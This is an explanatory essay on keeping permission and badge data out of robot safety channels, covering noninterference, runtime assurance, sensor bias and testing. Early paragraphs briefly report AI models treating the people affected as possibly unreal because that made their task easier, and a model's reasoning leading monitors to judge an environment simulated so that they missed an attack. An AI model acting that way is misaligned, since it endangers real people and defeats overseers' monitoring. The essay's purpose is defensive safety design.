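The comparison with a robot cell is imperfect because the burglar climbed into the robot's reach, whereas the models came to these companies. A better comparison is a robot that leaves its cell through an unlocked gate.

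Permission also matters differently in the two cases. A company that hires someone to test its security agrees to the break-in, which would otherwise be a crime, so a model should check its authorization before it breaks into anything. Someone with permission to enter a robot cell has not agreed to be hit by the robot, so the robot has no reason to check for permission before stopping. In both cases, the person in charge of the task cannot consent on behalf of everyone the task might hurt.

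Software also has no equivalent of the laser scanner, which detects a body regardless of what anyone has written about it. The models had to infer from text whether real people were at the other end, and their task was easier to finish if there were none. That weakness could soon matter for physical machines too, because in August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory equipment, including robotic arms.

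A second model may miss the first model's mistake if it relies on that model's account of the situation. Anthropic found that monitors which read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A safety check on a robot arm would have the same flaw if it got its information about who was in the room from the model controlling the arm.

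## Designing and testing for separation

Equal response requires a robot to do at least as much to protect a burglar as it would have done for a technician in the same place, moving in the same way. A designer who accepts this requirement needs to test it by comparing the two cases, because watching the robot stop for a burglar doesn't show what it would have done for a technician. Computer security has a precise method for stating such comparisons.

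### Deleting the badge events

Suppose a general and a clerk share a computer, and the clerk must learn nothing about the general's secret work. An administrator could limit which files the clerk may open, but the clerk might still notice that the disk fills up whenever the general is busy. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced a broader requirement, noninterference, which says that nothing the general does may change what the computer shows the clerk.

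Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains how to define this exactly. Take all the commands that both users have entered, delete the general's, and run the rest from the same starting point. If the clerk gets the same output in both runs, for every possible series of commands, the general does not interfere with the clerk. In slightly simplified notation,

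output(α, a) = output(purge(α), a)

where α is the series of commands so far, purge deletes the general's commands, and a is the clerk's next command. A single run can never show that the equation holds, because every check compares two.

In the warehouse, the badge system corresponds to the general and the robot's stop signal to the clerk's screen. An engineer would take the record of one evening, delete every badge event (entries, refusals, expiries and changes to the list), keep the scanner's readings, and rerun the control program. The stop signals should come at the same moments as before. Goguen, Meseguer and Rushby were writing about secrets, so using noninterference to compare how a machine treats people with and without permission extends their idea. It is not an established engineering practice.

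The programmer's after-hours rule fails this check. At night, the robot stops for an object in its protective field only if the technician has badged in. Otherwise, it treats the same object as a fallen crate and keeps moving.

Nobody can replay every possible evening, but Rushby proves a theorem that replaces the endless replays with three conditions on single steps. For the robot, they would be:

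- The stop signal depends only on the scanner's reading and the safety controller's memory.
- Each scanner reading changes that memory in the same way, whatever the badge list contains.
- A badge event never changes the memory.

Two runs that start with the same memory will then have the same memory at every step, no matter how many badge events occur in only one of them. An engineer can check all three conditions against the program and the wiring diagram.

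### A violation may cause a stop but never cancel one

Strict noninterference forbids too much. If someone forces the gate, the company may want the robot to stop at once, while the intruder is still six metres from the arm and outside the scanner's field. That stop makes the intruder safer, but it breaks the rule because it depends on whether the person is authorized.

A one-way version solves this. Rank the robot's responses as 0 for continuing, 1 for slowing and 2 for stopping. Let R(s, p) be its response when a person's position and motion are s and the badge record is p, and let B(s) be the response that position and motion call for by themselves, such as stopping for anything within 4.5 metres. The robot then has to satisfy

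R(s, p) ≥ B(s) for every p

so a badge record can make the response stronger than B(s) but never weaker. Equal response adds a comparison between people:

R(s, no permission) ≥ R(s, permission)

Testing that a robot protects unauthorized people at least as well as authorized ones is not enough unless it must also meet a minimum standard of protection for everyone. A robot that stopped for strangers but kept working beside anyone with a badge would pass the comparison, yet it could hit a burglar carrying a stolen badge. A robot with no working sensors would also pass, because it would treat everyone the same while detecting no one.

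Meeting the minimum isn't enough without the comparison either. Suppose a robot stops for everyone at 4.5 metres but also slows at eight metres for workers in radio vests. If its own sensors detect a person without a vest at eight metres and it doesn't slow, it meets the minimum but protects that person less. The company can correct this by having the robot slow for anyone it detects at that distance.

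A designer can guarantee the minimum by always using the stronger of two responses:

R(s, p) = max(B(s), A(p))

where A(p) is whatever extra caution the access system requests. The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either, so no value of A, whether correct, mistaken or forged, can bring the response below B. In hardware, this can be as simple as putting two switches in series on the supply to the robot's motors. Either switch can cut the power, and neither can restore it while the other is open. To satisfy the comparison as well, the access system should request extra caution only when permission is missing.

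In teaching mode, a technician's key lets the robot move while a person is close to it, which seems to break the rule. Rushby's work on encryption devices suggests how to handle this. In such a device, a message's text may reach the network only through the encryptor, and its address only through a bypass, with no other route between the two sides. A robot could likewise let permission affect the conditions for stopping only through the mode selector, which imposes the slow speed and the enabling device at the same moment. The designer should forbid any other route, such as code that shrinks the scanner's field whenever it recognizes a technician's badge.

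### A safety channel with its own sensors

The easiest way to keep badge data from weakening a stop is to keep it out of the part of the machine that does the stopping. The robot's planner, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, can receive camera images, tasks and a list of staff. A separate safety channel has its own sensors, processor and connection to the brakes, and receives no names, badges or lists. When the two conflict, the safety channel overrides the planner. If the robot should also stop when someone forces a gate, the access system can open its own switch on the motor supply without sending anything to the safety channel.

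A check on the planner can miss whatever its information leaves out, as with the monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, so the safety channel needs its own sensors. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that if the software's description of a scene omits a pedestrian, later reasoning can be correct about the description but wrong about the world. The monitor in their own design relies partly on a description like this, which lets engineers write more detailed safety rules but means the monitor could miss the same pedestrian as the planner. A laser scanner connected directly to the safety channel would not repeat the planner's omission, though it has its own blind spots.

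Engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. Its best-known pattern, Simplex, uses a simple, well-tested controller to guard a complicated one. Following the account by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, it would work like this in a mobile robot:

1. The planner proposes the next movement.
2. A monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after making it.
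3. If it could, the movement goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, a switch gives control to a backup controller, which brakes.
5. The backup controller keeps control until the system meets a condition for releasing it.

The monitor has to look ahead because a collision can become unavoidable before the robot touches anyone. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which will certainly hit it.

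The mobile robot in the earlier example, travelling at 1 metre per second, needed at least 1.57 metres between itself and a person walking towards it. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the gap can shrink by another 0.26 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore order the robot to brake as soon as the gap falls below 1.83 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error.

The release condition matters most when someone disappears from view. Suppose a cleaner walks into a scanner's field and then steps behind a pallet, where the scanner can't detect them. An unlatched system, which returns control as soon as the danger seems to be over, would restart the robot with the cleaner still there. A latched system keeps the robot stopped until a further condition is met, such as a deliberate reset.

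In May 2016, a system of this kind saved a student pilot who had passed out in an F-16 over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The software calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground and, without needing to determine why nobody was flying it, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

Runtime assurance also lets a company replace the planner without having to prove the new one safe from scratch. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. A powerful model may propose any movement, but the movement reaches the motors only while the safety conditions hold.

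### People, pallets and other vehicles

A channel that reacts to every object does not distinguish people from pallets. This matters little in a cell where few objects should enter the field, but it seriously limits a robot that has to drive up to pallets all day or share its space with automated vehicles.

Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project, is developing a camera system that uses AI to tell people from automated vehicles. A robot arm slows and then stops as a person approaches, but keeps its full speed beside a vehicle. The system also uses motion detection without AI, which is meant to catch people who are partly hidden or whose appearance the AI has not learned, such as workers in protective gear.

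A robot that slows only for objects it recognizes as people gives less protection to anyone whose appearance is unfamiliar. Slowing for everything except objects it positively identifies as vehicles would protect familiar and unfamiliar people equally, though the robot would sometimes slow unnecessarily. That rule would have suited Uber's test car in Tempe, which did not brake for a woman whom its software kept classifying as "other". A worker riding on the side of an automated truck could still be in danger if the robot identified only the truck, so the system should also look for anything that changes the truck's expected outline.

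### What a badge error does to the robot

Separation matters most when the access system is wrong. In a coupled version of the warehouse cell, the robot slows down only for people whose badges show training, and it ignores its scanner when the list shows nobody inside. In a separated version, the scanner stops the robot whenever it detects someone, while the badge system controls the gate and the alarm.

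| Error | Example | Coupled cell | Separated cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | The reader mistakes a visitor's badge for a technician's | The arm only slows, and may hit a visitor who does not know where it will move next | The visitor gets in, but the arm stops |
| False rejection | The reader refuses the technician, and a colleague holds the gate open | The list is empty, so the arm keeps moving and may hit the technician | The technician loses some time at the gate, and the arm stops |
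| Stale record | A contractor's badge expires while the contractor is inside | The contractor drops off the list, and the arm may start | The arm stays still |
| Outage | The badge computer fails and restarts with an empty list | The arm may start with people inside | The gate may need a manual release, but the arm stays still |
| Forged badge | The burglar copies a technician's badge | The arm only slows, and may hit the burglar | The burglar may steal some parcels, but the arm stops |

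The errors in the coupled cell endanger technicians and contractors as well as intruders. In the separated cell, the same errors lead to lost time or property, and a person is injured only if the scanner also fails or has a blind spot where they are standing. The access system still matters, because every false acceptance puts another person where such a failure could hurt them.

### When a vest hides the person wearing it

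Permission can still affect how a machine treats people even when badge data is kept out of the safety channel, because people with permission often dress differently. Road workers wear reflective strips, guards wear uniforms, and visitors wear ordinary clothes. If clothing changes how well a sensor detects people, the machine may treat people with and without permission differently, although nobody programmed it to.

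Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 kilometres per hour towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark. Over 167 trials, they varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints. The Subaru hit the dummy in 2 per cent of its trials, the Honda in 84 per cent and the Mazda in 88 per cent.

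The strips help human drivers recognize a moving person, but the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing them. Under the brightest street lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84 per cent on average for a dummy in plain black but not at all for one in black with strips. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a whole person. IIHS ran the tests, and in its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), its president called it "untenable" that safety clothing might make road workers harder for cars to recognize.

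The strips in that experiment were on black clothes, whereas real work clothing puts them on bright fluorescent material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report from the American motoring organisation, tested the real thing. AAA sent a dummy across the path of four newer cars, first in ordinary clothes and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips. By day, the clothing made little difference. At night, the cars avoided the dummy this often:

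| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four cars | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Overall, the high-visibility clothes seemed to help slightly, but the Honda gave no warning and did not brake in any run with them. It had responded in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes. Five runs is a small sample. If clothing had no effect and the car happened to respond in three runs out of ten, all three would be ordinary-clothes runs about one time in twelve. The result is more convincing because Kidd and Spivey found the same weakness in another Honda model.

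Some designers make the opposite mistake and detect clothing instead of the person wearing it. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle that detects the reflective strips on workers' vests. The vehicle's developers tested this by walking close to it in vests while it was parked, and by throwing vests at it while it was moving. Stopping for a thrown vest would show only that the vehicle can detect vests, so it needs another way to detect people who aren't wearing one. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that recognizes clothing by how it reflects different wavelengths of light, and warns that the camera may work less well if a person is wearing little, or if mud, water or dust covers the fabric.

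*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of images. The detectors missed children more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set, and the average gap was about 20 percentage points. Newer detectors may do better. Children are also less likely than adults to have permission to be near a machine, so a detector that misses children more often protects unpermitted people less well, even if its designers never thought about permission.

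### The same path, with and without a badge

AAA's method needs only small changes to test for equal response in a warehouse. AAA put the dummy on a robotic platform that followed the same path at 5 kilometres per hour in every run, and repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 kilometres per hour. Because everything else was held steady, a consistent difference between the two sets of runs probably came from the clothing.

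For the robot cell, a tester would choose several approach paths, including the gate, the low part of the fence and the conveyor gap, and send an adult-sized and a child-sized dummy along each. On every path, the tester would change one thing at a time:

- a valid badge, an expired badge or none;
- a work vest or ordinary clothes;
- a uniform or ordinary clothes.

The tester should mix up the order of the runs so that warm brakes or fading daylight don't affect one condition more than another. The tester should also decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure, since no two runs are identical.

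On each run, testers need to measure how far away the robot detects the dummy, how long it takes to stop, and how close it comes. Together, these measurements help locate a fault. If the robot detects a dummy without a badge at the usual distance but takes half a second longer to stop, its software may be waiting for a response from the badge computer. If it doesn't detect a dummy without a vest until it is a metre closer than usual, the sensor probably depends on the vest.

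Measurements also show differences that don't appear in a pass-or-fail result. AAA's Camry avoided the dummy in every run at night, but it stopped about 1.7 metres away on average when the dummy wore ordinary clothes and 1.5 metres away when it wore high-visibility clothes. That gap could easily be due to chance, because there were so few runs and the stopping distances with ordinary clothes varied by almost 70 centimetres. It would still be a good reason to do more runs.

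The tester must also compare every result with the required minimum, because a robot that stops ten centimetres too close to everyone treats people equally but is still dangerous.

### How many runs are enough

Five successful stops are very weak evidence that a robot stops reliably. If it fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n runs can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three).

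With 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. The shortcut is too crude for very small numbers of runs, but the exact calculation gives a limit of 45 per cent for five clean runs. The Camry's perfect score in the tests with ordinary clothes therefore does not rule out a system that fails two times in five.

The limit applies separately to each condition, so a tester who wants to show a failure rate below 1 per cent both with and without a badge needs 600 runs, which take 20 hours at two minutes each. If the robot fails once in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the tester should find out what went wrong before calculating further. Results from 300 runs along one path with an adult dummy are not evidence of how the robot would respond to a child crawling through the conveyor gap.

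Physical tests cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that engineers expect of safety electronics. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a robot would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without one. Engineers therefore calculate such rates from the reliability of the components. They should establish that the safety channel is independent of badge data by inspecting the design. If no wire or message carries badge data to that channel, they do not need 3,000 runs to show that the badge has no effect on it.

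If some connection remains, the engineer can test it by replaying recorded data, which is much faster than moving a dummy. The engineer records the scanner's readings from real approaches and feeds them to the control program repeatedly, changing only the badge record. The computer can compare thousands of pairs overnight, and any pair in which the missing badge leads to a weaker or later stop reveals a fault. Replays do not test the sensors or the brakes, so the tester still needs the dummy to check whether a vest changes detection.

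### Attacks on the safety channel

An attacker may deliberately cause the errors that otherwise happen by accident. In the coupled cell, someone who breaks into the badge computer and empties the list can make the robot ignore its scanner. In the separated cell, the same attacker can open the gate or stop the robot needlessly, but cannot make the robot run into anyone without also defeating the safety channel.

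*S3A* (2012) describes a way to protect that channel. In a version called System-Level Simplex, engineers move the backup controller and the switching logic to a dedicated chip, separate from the processor that runs the complicated controller. In S3A, the switching logic also monitors the computer for signs of intrusion, in addition to checking for physical danger. An attacker who takes over the complicated controller would still have to get past the separate chip, which can bring the machine to a safe state.

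The separate chip does not help if an attacker can change the scanner's settings. Someone must be able to adjust the size of the protective field when the company moves a conveyor, and an attacker with network access to that setting might shrink the field to nothing. The company should strictly control who may change the safety settings.

The 2025 edition of ISO's robot safety standard has a clause on cybersecurity for finished robot cells. Companies must now assess cybersecurity risks, according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by an engineer who served on the committee. The standard refers them to IEC TS 63074, a specification on security threats to machine safety systems, which relies on IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control system security. The engineer wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443, and the committee is working on further guidance.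 The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) notes that the new requirements cover cybersecurity only as far as it affects robot safety. They would apply to an attack that shrinks the area a scanner monitors, but not to one that only steals the staff list.

### What separation costs

The most common drawback is unnecessary stops. Suppose the robot stops 12 times a day for crates and litter, for 40 seconds each time, and loses eight minutes of work. A camera that identifies crates might prevent nine of those stops and save six minutes a day. But if people approach the robot 10,000 times a year and the camera misclassifies one in 10,000 of them as a crate, the robot will fail to stop for about one person a year. These figures are invented, but a company should calculate its own before deciding that the stops are a nuisance.

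Needless stops can also lead people to switch the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the F-16's ground-avoidance system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed to have it act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with elevator doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening for no reason, because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. A robot cell is usually more like the elevator, since stopping an arm reduces production slightly, while a sudden pull-up can endanger a jet's pilot.

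Separate sensors and processors also cost money, though the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 may reduce that cost. The previous edition required, by default, safety functions that could tolerate a single fault, which usually meant duplicating parts. According to ELE Times, the new edition drops the mandatory duplication and instead limits the calculated rate of dangerous failures to about 4.4 in ten million hours, a limit that a sufficiently reliable single channel can meet.

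The extra sensors are hardest to justify in a confined zone, where a fence already keeps everyone out. If the company adds them to every truck inside, it pays for a second protection that may never detect a person, and the trucks will stop for each piece of loose packaging. If the fence is low enough to justify the sensors anyway, the company will have to leave them on even when the badge list is empty, because anyone they detect will probably not be on the list.
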